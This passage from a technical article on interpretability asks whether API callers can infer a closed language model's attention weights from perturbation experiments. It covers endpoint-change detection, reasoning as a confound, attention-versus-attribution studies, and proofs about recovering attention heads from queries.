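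*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test for such changes that needs only returned text. The test samples replies to about 25 prompts from two sources, such as an API and a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether replies from different sources match at fewer positions than replies from the same source. With 10 samples per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against altered models, such as those with weights stored at lower precision to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Some were further from those weights than a different model would be.

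Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and compared the average log-probabilities of the first output token from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing during a month-long experiment. No provider confirmed a particular change. The detection threshold was deliberately high, so smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

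Unofficial resellers add another risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to these "shadow APIs" and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different replies from the official ones. The paper warns that a dishonest service could still pass, because the test covers only the prompts used.

A dishonest provider could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case, but its method requires the auditor to run the advertised model locally, which rules out closed models. Partial replacement makes a perturbation score a weighted average over two models. If an edit has an effect of 0.05 on the advertised model and −0.05 on the substitute, and a fifth of the requests go to the substitute, the measured effect will average 0.03.

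Chauvin and colleagues also mention that a provider might choose the model variant according to the query. An edit could then change which variant answers, and randomizing the order of the queries would not remove that difference. The score would reflect a real effect of the edit on the service, even if neither variant's output depended on the edited word.

### Reasoning as a route from the edit to the answer

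A reasoning model first samples an intermediate text $r$ and then an answer $y$ that depends on both the prompt and that text. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) .$$

An edit that changes $x$ to $x'$ can affect both factors, and the total effect splits exactly into two parts:

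$$P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x') = \underbrace{\sum_r P(r\mid x)\big[P(y\mid x,r)-P(y\mid x',r)\big]}_{\text{reasoning held fixed}} + \underbrace{\sum_r \big[P(r\mid x)-P(r\mid x')\big]P(y\mid x',r)}_{\text{reasoning changes}} .$$

Suppose a model is asked whether to interview a job candidate, and its reasoning concludes that the candidate is either "suitable" or "overqualified". It then answers "yes" with probability 0.95 if the conclusion was "suitable" and 0.05 if it was "overqualified", whatever else the prompt contains. If an edit to the prompt lowers the chance of the "suitable" conclusion from 0.6 to 0.4, the yes-rate falls from 0.59 to 0.41. With the reasoning held fixed, the edit has no effect, so the whole drop of 0.18 comes from the changed reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model attends to the edited word when it writes the answer.

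Log-probabilities would help little here even if the API returned them. In this example, each call would give the probability of "yes" after one sampled piece of reasoning, either 0.95 or 0.05, so the caller would still have to average over many calls, only a fifth fewer than without log-probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero would not reliably make the reasoning the same on every call either. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into entirely different chains of thought.

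Researchers with open-weight models can separate the two routes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first few sentences of this reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times.

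As the researchers inserted more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so no head could attend to it, and it could influence the answer only through the inserted text. The experiment does not measure how much of the hint's total effect comes through that text. They chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and such text would probably favour that answer regardless of how the text was produced.

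Holding the reasoning fixed can also pair a prompt with reasoning that the model would not have written for it. If the reasoning mentions that Dave lives in Palm Coast, deleting the city from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model's input. In other tests, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect when inserted into a model's reasoning, while sentences that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects. They recommend sampling replacements from the model. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also does this, measuring how one sentence of the reasoning affects later ones by comparing continuations that keep the sentence with continuations sampled from just before it.

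All these experiments require control over the reasoning text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has it, and so does a customer whose provider lets them write the start of the model's output and have the model continue it. Callers of the main closed models don't have it, because they receive at most a summary of the reasoning and so cannot copy the original into an edited prompt. They can ask for visible working and paste that into both prompts, but any hidden reasoning can still vary. A perturbation experiment on these models therefore measures the total effect of an edit, including any effect through changes in the reasoning.

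More samples make the estimate of that total effect more precise, but they do not turn it into an attention weight. A model computes new attention weights for every text, so 1,570 runs with different hidden reasoning produce 1,570 different sets of weights, and the average effect is not an estimate of any of them. Without reasoning, repeated calls for a one-word answer use the same weights apart from rounding, but those weights still cannot be recovered by adding samples. The two heads in the earlier example had identical deletion effects, so they could not be distinguished even with a million samples of each single-token deletion.

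## Comparisons in models whose attention can be read

With an open-weight model, researchers can record the attention weights on a text, perturb the same text, and check whether the weights agree with the perturbation scores. The earliest comparisons, from 2019, used small text classifiers, while recent ones use language models and models that reason about images. Attention averaged over heads usually predicts perturbation effects poorly. Combinations of heads fitted to measured effects predict them much better, which might suggest that attention can be inferred from effects.

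### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a kind of classifier that was common before transformers. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights that add up to 1, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each word has exactly one attention weight, so comparing scores with attention doesn't require choosing among heads, layers or reading positions.

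For each text, they ranked the words by leave-one-out score, here the change in the predicted probabilities, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight. They did the same with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Ranges in the table cover the different classes in the dataset.

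| Dataset | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradients, recurrent | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, hospital notes | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
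| Sentence-pair inference (SNLI) | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.30 means that leave-one-out scores and attention weights rank about 65% of word pairs in a film review in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Using the scores to guess which of two words has the larger attention weight would therefore give the wrong answer about a third of the time.

The last column comes from a simpler network in which each vector depends only on its own word. Agreement was much better, and the correlation with leave-one-out scores rose by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weaker agreement. It can put information about any word into any vector, so the weight on the vector at "waste" is not simply a weight on the word "waste". Relays cause the same problem in a transformer.

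Leave-one-out scores generally correlated much better with gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to arbitrary, which could by itself lower the correlation with attention, but this noise should have affected both comparisons.

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 with either set.

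The deletion formula for a single head suggests how this can happen. If the recurrent network has spread the same information over all positions, the vectors are nearly alike, so their average hardly depends on the attention weights. The clearest exception, hospital notes of patients with diabetes, fits this explanation. A few words in those notes nearly determine the diagnosis, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot.

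Serrano and Smith tested the attention layer separately from the network below it. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which is the operation the deletion formula describes. One of their classifiers attends to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and they altered only its sentence weights. Zeroing the largest sentence weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the predicted class.

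They then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. If attention weights ranked items correctly by importance, removing the most attended items first should have changed the class after few removals. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often took fewer. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

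Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises their main objections to the altered weights. Some of the datasets did not need attention, because a model with fixed, equal weights performed about as well. Shuffling the weights should have little effect in such cases, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to imitate the original predictions with different attention, its weights differed less from the originals than the weights in the earlier experiment had. Its weights were also less useful to a simpler classifier than the original weights were.

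Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are not the one true explanation of a prediction, but that the experiments had not ruled them out as an explanation. They accepted the correlation tests. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues later rejected those tests too, because a low correlation is evidence against attention as an explanation only if the other measure is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little agreement among a range of attribution methods.

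That objection matters when deciding which method explains a model best. Anyone who wants to read a perturbation score as an attention weight still needs the two numbers to agree, whichever is the better explanation.

### What carries over from recurrent models

The correlations in the table are not estimates for current language models. In a recurrent network, unlike in a standard transformer, information moves between words without attention, so a word could change the prediction even if its own vector received almost no weight. Serrano and Smith also note that they did not test attention with several heads or attention in lower layers.

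The old classifiers were easier to compare in one respect, because nobody had to combine thousands of attention weights per word first. But the likely cause of the disagreement also applies to transformers. Attention weights matched the input words well when each vector represented only its own word, and poorly when earlier computation had mixed information from different words, as happens in every transformer layer after the first.

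### Averaged attention in current language models

The most common way to combine the weights is to average them over all heads and layers. *ContextCite* used this average as one of its baselines. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that it was the best attention-based method in that comparison. For some models, the average predicted the effects of ablations almost as well as ContextCite's linear surrogate did, but for others it was very inaccurate. A caller using a closed model would not know whether the average was accurate for that model.

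*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with a perturbation score in six open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: completing a fact, such as the sport LeBron James plays; completing a related pair of words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", with a distracting sentence between them; and continuing a Wikipedia text.

The researchers graded each set of importance scores by randomly masking parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its score and measuring the effect on the prediction. Each grade is the logarithm of a ratio to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random. The table gives averages over the six models. Occlusion is a perturbation method that scores parts of the input by hiding them and measuring how the model's confidence changes.

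| Importance scores | Facts | Word pairs | Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Occlusion beat both attention measures in all 18 combinations of model and task. On facts, attention was no better than random scores on average. The test perturbs the input, which favours occlusion, but it does show that these two summaries of attention predict perturbation effects badly.

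The word-pair column appears to contain a copying error, because the published results for the two Gemma models are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten methods in the full comparison. But occlusion was also well ahead in the other four models.

### Fitting a coefficient to each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how much attention heads differ by asking Phi-3.5-mini how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was in an American football report. When the model listed his field goals in its answer, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended mostly to seemingly unrelated words. The token with the highest average attention had no obvious connection to the answer.

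Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head its own coefficient. Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s$, added up over the tokens of the source and averaged over the tokens of the reply. The score of the source is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient of that head. If all coefficients are equal, the score is proportional to average attention, and this is where the fit starts. It then proceeds as follows:

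1. Take 2,000 training prompts with the model's replies, and record every head's attention to every source.
2. For each prompt, draw 32 random ablations, each of which removes every source with probability one half, and measure the log-odds of a sentence from the original reply.
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients to make the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measured log-odds.

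The fit takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes through the network. After that, scoring a new text requires no ablations. On Llama-3.1-8B, computing the scores took less than half the time of a single pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with one summarisation dataset and three question-answering datasets, using 400 examples from each. They also applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the output of a larger one, and traced its answers back to sentences and tokens in its own reasoning. (*Thought Anchors* also compares perturbation with attention inside a reasoning text, setting its resampling scores beside attention-based measures of the same steps.)

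AT2 outperformed both average attention and gradients on all three models, as measured by the log-probability drop after removing the top five sources and by the linear datamodeling score. On both measures, it performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Coefficients fitted to a general set of instructions worked about as well as those fitted to the task at hand.

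Attention weights therefore contain much of the information needed to predict ablation effects, although a plain average can hide it. The layers whose weights matter most also differ between models. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread fairly evenly across the layers of the other two models.

AT2 removes a source by masking attention to its tokens in every head of every layer. Attention weights should be especially good at predicting the effect of this kind of removal, because the mask acts directly on them. An API caller can only delete or replace text, so AT2's accuracy for masked tokens may not carry over to the caller's scores.

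Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe a limit that better coefficients would not remove. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and samples "cat". Its heads probably attended to words that support either answer, because the attention weights were computed before the word was sampled. But a perturbation score for "cat" should be high for words that support "cat" and may be negative for words that support "dog". AT2 also ignores interactions between sources, such as those in the two ferry prompts.

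### Images and long reasoning

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to four vision-language models that reason at length before they answer. Its method, vStream, is meant to show users, while the model is still writing, which parts of an image each step of the reasoning depends on. It divides the image into regions, such as objects or blocks of text, blocks attention to random sets of these regions, and fits one coefficient per head to the resulting changes in log-probability. The fit used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each.

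Each range in the table covers the averages of the four models over five kinds of task, including mathematics, documents and computer code.

| Scores for image regions | Linear datamodeling score | Log-probability drop, top five regions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| One coefficient per head | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

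Random scores would ideally have a datamodeling score near zero. They probably reach 0.3 here because they are all positive, so their sum increases as more of the image remains visible, as does the likelihood of the original text. Average attention scores only about 0.1 above this baseline, while the fitted coefficients score about 0.4 above it.

The coefficients depended on the task more than AT2's results suggest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, coefficients fitted to mathematics problems scored 0.72 on new mathematics problems but 0.54 on documents, where coefficients fitted to documents scored 0.70. Fitting the coefficients to a mixture of all tasks restored the full accuracy. The same attention weight in the same head can therefore correspond to different effects in different kinds of prompts.

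Predictions also got worse in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The match between predicted and actual effects began to fall about 20% of the way through, while it stayed stable in successful reasoning. This may be partly because Kang and colleagues fitted the coefficients only to examples that the model had answered correctly.

### A password in irrelevant text

The checks so far compare scores with measured ablation effects. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead designed prompts where they knew in advance which tokens ought to matter. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage, then asked LLaMA-2-7B for the password. After checking that the answer was right, they computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence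 and the question.

The tests covered attention rollout, AtMan and AT2, along with gradient methods and an approximation to Shapley values. Even in the shortest prompts, over half of the total score went to irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did hardly better than giving every token the same score. A heat map for a 1,000-token prompt shows that AT2 gave substantial scores to common function words and punctuation in the irrelevant passage.

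This can be consistent with AT2's good results, because the hit ratio is a much stricter measure than a ranking. Suppose 50 relevant tokens each score 0.01 and 1,000 irrelevant ones each score 0.001. Every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one, so removing the top 50 would remove exactly the relevant ones. Yet the hit ratio is only $0.5/1.5$, or 33%. With 4,000 irrelevant tokens it falls to 11%, although the ranking is still perfect. The hit ratio should therefore fall somewhat with length even if the ranking gets no worse. A ratio close to what equal scores would give, about 1% in the longer example, is a real failure.

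Zhang and colleagues also assume that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. This may be slightly wrong for perturbation scores, because deleting a filler sentence shifts the positions of other tokens and frees attention for them. A small score on filler can therefore be a correct measurement of a small effect. The metric may also score attention-based methods too highly, because it counts everything in the system prompt as relevant, including the first token, which is usually an attention sink.

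In another experiment, they put three conflicting passwords into the prompt, and the model preferred the first, "Yin". They then added a growing bias to the second message's attention scores before the softmax. This raised the probability of its password, "Vin", from about 14% to about 40%, above that of "Yin". A targeted change to attention can therefore reverse a language model's answer, even though shuffling the weights of the 2019 classifiers often changed nothing.

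### Running AT2 backwards

AT2 uses attention weights to predict a source's effect. A large effect doesn't prove that the attention on that source was high, because AT2 adds up the weights of all the heads, and different sets of weights can have the same sum.

Suppose a model has only two heads, with AT2 coefficients of 2 and 1, and the prompt has three sources. The table shows two possible patterns of attention.

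| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1, first head | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pattern 1, second head | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pattern 2, first head | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Pattern 2, second head | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AT2 score under either pattern | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In pattern 1, the first head attends most to A and the second head attends least to A. Pattern 2 reverses this. The average attention on A is 0.35 in one pattern and 0.50 in the other. But AT2 predicts exactly the same effects for both patterns, so even a caller who measured those effects without error could not tell which pattern produced them.

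Larger models make the problem much worse. With $H$ heads and $n$ sources that together make up the whole text, there are $Hn$ unknown weights. Each head's weights must add up to 1, and each source's score supplies one further equation. Since one of these equations follows from the others, the weights can still change in

$$(H-1)(n-1)$$

independent directions without changing any score. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and a prompt of 20 sentences, that is 19,437 directions.

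If AT2's formula were exactly right, deleting several sources at once would add no information. The formula's prediction for any set of sources is the sum of their separate scores, so its predictions for all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 sentences depend on the same 20 scores. A real model departs from this formula, and the departures carry further information about what happens inside it, but AT2 has no way to convert them into attention weights.

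The example also assumes that the caller knows the coefficients, but fitting them requires the attention weights that the caller lacks. Coefficients from an open model would be a guess about a different network, and Kang and colleagues found that they can change with the task even within one model. In the vStream experiments, predictions from the weighted sums explained about 65% of the variance in actual effects, so a caller could not precisely recover even the weighted sum from a measured effect.

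Real attention heads produce some of the mathematically possible patterns more often than others. A researcher who had recorded attention weights and perturbation effects for many texts in an open model could learn that large effects usually occur with strong attention from certain heads, and use this to guess the weights on a new text. The guess might be good on average, but most of the information in it would come from the recorded weights, and checking it in a closed model would require the weights that the API withholds.

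## When queries alone determine attention

AT2's formula does not determine the attention weights, partly because the caller starts from one prompt and only removes parts of it. A caller who can choose every input and knows what kind of model produces the outputs can learn much more, and if the model is small enough, can determine its attention weights exactly from queries.

### Recovering a single head

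Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a model that consists of one attention head. Its input is a sequence of $N$ vectors, each with $d$ entries, and its output is one number:

$$f(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, x_i^\top v, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top W x_N)}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_j^\top W x_N)} .$$

The last vector supplies the query. The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The vector $v$ combines its value and output matrices, so each token's value is a single number, $x_i^\top v$. The learner, this literature's term for whoever queries the model, sees only $f(X)$ and has to find $W$ and $v$. Anyone who knows $W$ can compute the head's attention weights on any input.

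The learner starts with sequences of length one. A single token gets all the attention, so $W$ has no effect and the output is the token's value. By sending the $d$ unit vectors (a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere) one at a time, the learner gets the $d$ entries of $v$.

To find $W$, the learner sends sequences of two tokens, $u + e_j$ followed by $e_j$, where $e_j$ is the $j$-th unit vector and $u$ is any vector the learner likes. With only two tokens, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ of the difference between their scores, which here is $u^\top W e_j$. The output is

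$$y = v_j + a_1\, u^\top v, \qquad a_1 = \sigma(u^\top W e_j) .$$

The learner already knows $v$, so it can solve for the attention weight and then invert the sigmoid:

$$a_1 = \frac{y - v_j}{u^\top v}, \qquad u^\top W e_j = \log\frac{a_1}{1-a_1} .$$

The left-hand equation is the earlier formula for solving for a weight, and the length-one inputs supply the token value that an API caller lacks. Each two-token query gives one linear equation for column $j$ of $W$, so a column takes $d$ queries and the whole matrix takes $d^2$. Adding the $d$ length-one queries brings the total to $d + d^2$.

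Suppose $d = 2$, $v = (2, 1)$, and the rows of $W$ are $(1, 2)$ and $(0, -1)$. The learner doesn't know $v$ or $W$, but six queries are enough.

| Input | Output | Weight on first token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | $v_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | $v_2 = 1$ |
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 3.462 | 0.731 | $W_{11} = 1$ |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2.500 | 0.500 | $W_{21} = 0$ |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 2.762 | 0.881 | $W_{12} = 2$ |
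| (0, 2), (0, 1) | 1.269 | 0.269 | $W_{22} = -1$ |

In the third row, for example, the weight is $(3.462 - 2)/2 = 0.731$, and its log-odds are 1. The learner can now compute the attention weights for inputs it has never sent. For the sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), the scores are 3, −1 and 2, so the weights are 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27.

The null-space argument of Brunner and colleagues does not apply here, because it concerns a single output and the learner collects many. The method fails only if $v$ is zero, since the output is then zero for every input and any $W$ would fit.

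Recovering $W$ for a real head takes fewer than $d^2$ queries because the head's query and key vectors have far fewer entries than the residual stream. If those vectors have $r$ entries, Bhattamishra and colleagues recover $W$ with a number of queries proportional to $rd$.

The learner can also recover the attention weights when a feed-forward layer follows the head, if that layer uses ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, and adds no constants. The learner sends each input twice, the second time with the sign of every token reversed. The attention weights stay the same because each score is a product of two tokens, so the two minus signs cancel. Subtracting the second output from the first removes the nonlinearity, because $\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z$. The result is the output of a single head, so the same method applies, again unless the combined value vector is zero.

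### How exact the outputs must be

Inverting the sigmoid can magnify small errors because log-odds change steeply near 0 and 1. If the score difference is 1, the attention weight is 0.731, and an error of 0.00001 in the weight changes the recovered score by 0.00005. If the difference is 10, the weight is 0.99995, and the same error can change the score by 0.25. An error of 0.001 could push the estimated weight above 1, where log-odds are undefined.

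Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid the steep regions by scaling their tokens so that the score differences stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They assume that every output is within $\tau$ of the true value. They also assume that $v$ has length at most 1, that its nonzero entries are at least $\mu$ in magnitude, and that the learner knows an upper bound $B \ge 2$ on the size of $W$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). About $d^2$ queries then recover $v$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_v$ and $W$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_W$, provided that

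$$\tau \le C \min\left\{\mu,\ \frac{\varepsilon_v}{\sqrt d},\ \frac{\mu\,\varepsilon_W}{B^2 d}\right\}$$

for some constant $C$. In the proof, the constant for the last term is 1/80 if $v$ has no zero entries. With $d = 4096$, $B = 10$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_W = 0.1$, the guarantee covers output errors of up to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. If the output were a yes-rate near 50% and the learner had to estimate it by counting replies, a standard error that small would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ samples per query. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so another method might tolerate more noise.

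Another variant comes closer to an API that returns only text. The learner gets one bit per query, which is 1 if the output is positive, and searches for inputs at which the bit flips. This still recovers $W$ to any chosen accuracy, along with the direction of $v$, if every entry of $v$ is clearly different from zero. But the proven bound on the number of queries grows at least as fast as $d^6$, and the proof assumes that every bit is correct.

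### Several heads

With several heads, the output is a sum in which each head has its own $W_h$ and $v_h$. Bhattamishra and colleagues give an example where queries cannot determine these parameters. All the heads have the same matrix $W$, and head $h$ has the vector $\lambda_h b$, where the shares $\lambda_h$ add up to 1. The output depends on $b$ but not on the shares. With two heads, splitting $b$ evenly gives the same output on every input as splitting it 90% to 10%.

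In this example, both heads use the same $W$ however $b$ is divided, so they have the same attention weights on every text. The outputs leave open only how the two heads share the values. The example therefore shows that queries cannot recover all the parameters, but it doesn't settle whether queries determine the attention patterns.

In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove that queries determine the attention weights of every head that affects the output. They merge heads that have the same $W_h$ by adding their $v_h$, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. Two models that give the same outputs on all three-token inputs must have the same remaining merged heads.

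To find the merged heads, the learner sends one token $q + tu$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$, where $t$ is any fixed number except zero. Head $h$ gives the first token a weight of $r_h/(m + r_h)$, with $r_h = \exp(t\,u^\top W_h q)$, so adding copies of $q$ dilutes the first token at a different rate in each head. The learner subtracts the output for $q$ alone, which leaves

$$R(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}, \qquad c_h = t\,u^\top v_h .$$

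Suppose there are two heads, with $r = 1$ and $c = 2$ in one and $r = 3$ and $c = 1$ in the other. For $m$ from 1 to 4, $R(m)$ is 1.75, 1.27, 1.00 and 0.83. A sum of two such fractions always has the form

$$R(m) = \frac{p_1 m + p_0}{m^2 + q_1 m + q_0},$$

and four measurements are enough to find the four unknown coefficients. The result is $(5m + 9)/(m^2 + 4m + 3)$. Its denominator is zero at $m = -1$ and $m = -3$, so the two values of $r$ are 1 and 3. With one copy of $q$, the heads therefore gave the first token weights of 0.50 and 0.75, although the learner only ever saw the sum of their outputs.

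The learner still has to determine which results for different choices of $u$ belong to the same head. Suppose one choice gives scores of 0 and 1.1, and another gives 0.5 and 2. A head's score for the sum of the two choices is the sum of its scores for each, so the learner also queries the sum. Scores of 0.5 and 3.1 would mean that 0 belongs with 0.5 and 1.1 with 2, while scores of 2 and 1.6 would mean that 0 belongs with 2 and 1.1 with 0.5.

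For $H$ merged heads, the whole procedure takes

$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries of at most $2H + 1$ tokens each. Two heads with $d = 4$ take 125 queries. A layer with 32 heads and $d = 4096$, which are realistic sizes, takes about 2.1 billion queries to find 537 million unknown numbers. At ten queries per second, this would last nearly seven years, although the learner could send many queries at once because the method fixes them all in advance.

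### Rounding errors and invisible heads

Kim and Kim tested their method on randomly generated models. With outputs and calculations accurate to 180 digits, it recovered every head in each of 800 models, the largest of which had $d = 128$ and eight heads. They then rounded only the outputs to double precision, the standard computer format with about 16 significant digits. The table shows how many of 100 models the method recovered with a parameter error below 0.01. The last column is for a version that queries more single tokens directly instead of calculating their outputs from earlier results.

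| Size of the model | Original method | With extra one-token queries |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 3$, 2 heads | 99 | 100 |
| $d = 3$, 4 heads | 1 | 31 |
| $d = 3$, 8 heads | 0 | 0 |
| $d = 8$, 4 heads | 0 | 0 |

In a separate test with artificial errors, the parameter error was proportional to the output error. The median ratio of parameter error to output error was about 7 million for two heads with $d = 3$, and $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ for four heads with $d = 4$. In the larger case, an output error of $10^{-16}$ would typically cause a parameter error of about 0.1.

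A better algorithm might cope with more rounding, but queries cannot detect some heads even when the outputs are exact. A head with $v_h = 0$ contributes nothing to the output, wherever it attends. Two heads with the same $W$ and opposite $v$ cancel each other on every input. Such a head might give a word an attention weight of 0.9, but a researcher would have to inspect the model's internals to find out.

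When the outputs contain noise, heads that nearly cancel can also be impossible to detect from queries. Kim and Kim prove this for tokens that are single numbers, which makes $W$ and $v$ numbers too. Suppose one model has two heads with $W$ equal to 0 and 0.000001, and $v$ equal to 1 and −1. For tokens between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds 0.000001 in magnitude. The same is true of a second model with the same $v$ but with $W$ equal to 1 and 1.000001. If outputs may be wrong by 0.000001, the learner could receive zero for every query to either model, and no algorithm could tell them apart. Yet on the sequence −1, 1, the first model's heads give each token about half their attention, while the second model's heads give about 0.12 to the first token and 0.88 to the second.

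### The assumptions and a commercial model

Both recovery methods depend on conditions that commercial language models do not meet.

| Condition in the proofs | Commercial language model |
|---|---|
| The learner can send any real vectors. | The API accepts tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the caller does not know their vectors. |
| The learner can send a single token alone. | The serving software adds markers and sometimes a system prompt. |
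| Copies of a token have the same key. | The key also depends on the position. |
| The output is an exact number. | The API returns text and, at best, fluctuating log-probabilities for a few candidates. |
| The model has one attention layer. | The model has dozens of layers. |
| There is no residual stream or normalisation. | Every layer has both. |
| The learner knows $d$ and at least an upper limit on the number of heads. | Providers seldom publish the architecture. |

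These differences are not equally serious. In a single-head model without positions, for example, the learner could use ordinary words instead of freely chosen vectors. One query per word would give its value, and one query per ordered pair of different words would give the weight between them, as long as their values differ. The learner could then calculate the attention on any text from these weights. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would require 2.5 billion queries, so choosing the vectors freely mainly reduces the number of queries. Free choice matters more with several heads, because Kim and Kim match the heads using tokens whose vectors are sums of other vectors, and a vocabulary is unlikely to contain such words.

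A residual stream would also cause little difficulty in a one-layer model whose output is otherwise linear. Kim and Kim subtract the output for $q$ alone from the output for a sequence ending in $q$. Both inputs have the same last token, so anything the residual stream carries directly from that token to the output cancels. Normalisation is harder to handle because it divides by the length of the combined vector, which mixes the contributions of all the heads.

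Callers may also know something about the architecture, since researchers have used production APIs to infer some sizes, such as the width of the residual stream.

Depth makes the problem much harder. Attention in the second layer reads the vectors that the first layer produced, and the caller cannot choose these vectors freely or see what the second layer adds to them.

### What many layers require

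*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a neural network design with $q$ adjustable parameters, almost any $2q + 1$ test inputs, or probes, are enough to distinguish one network from all others of that design. Two parameter settings that give the same outputs on those probes give the same outputs on every other input of the same kind, however many layers the network has.

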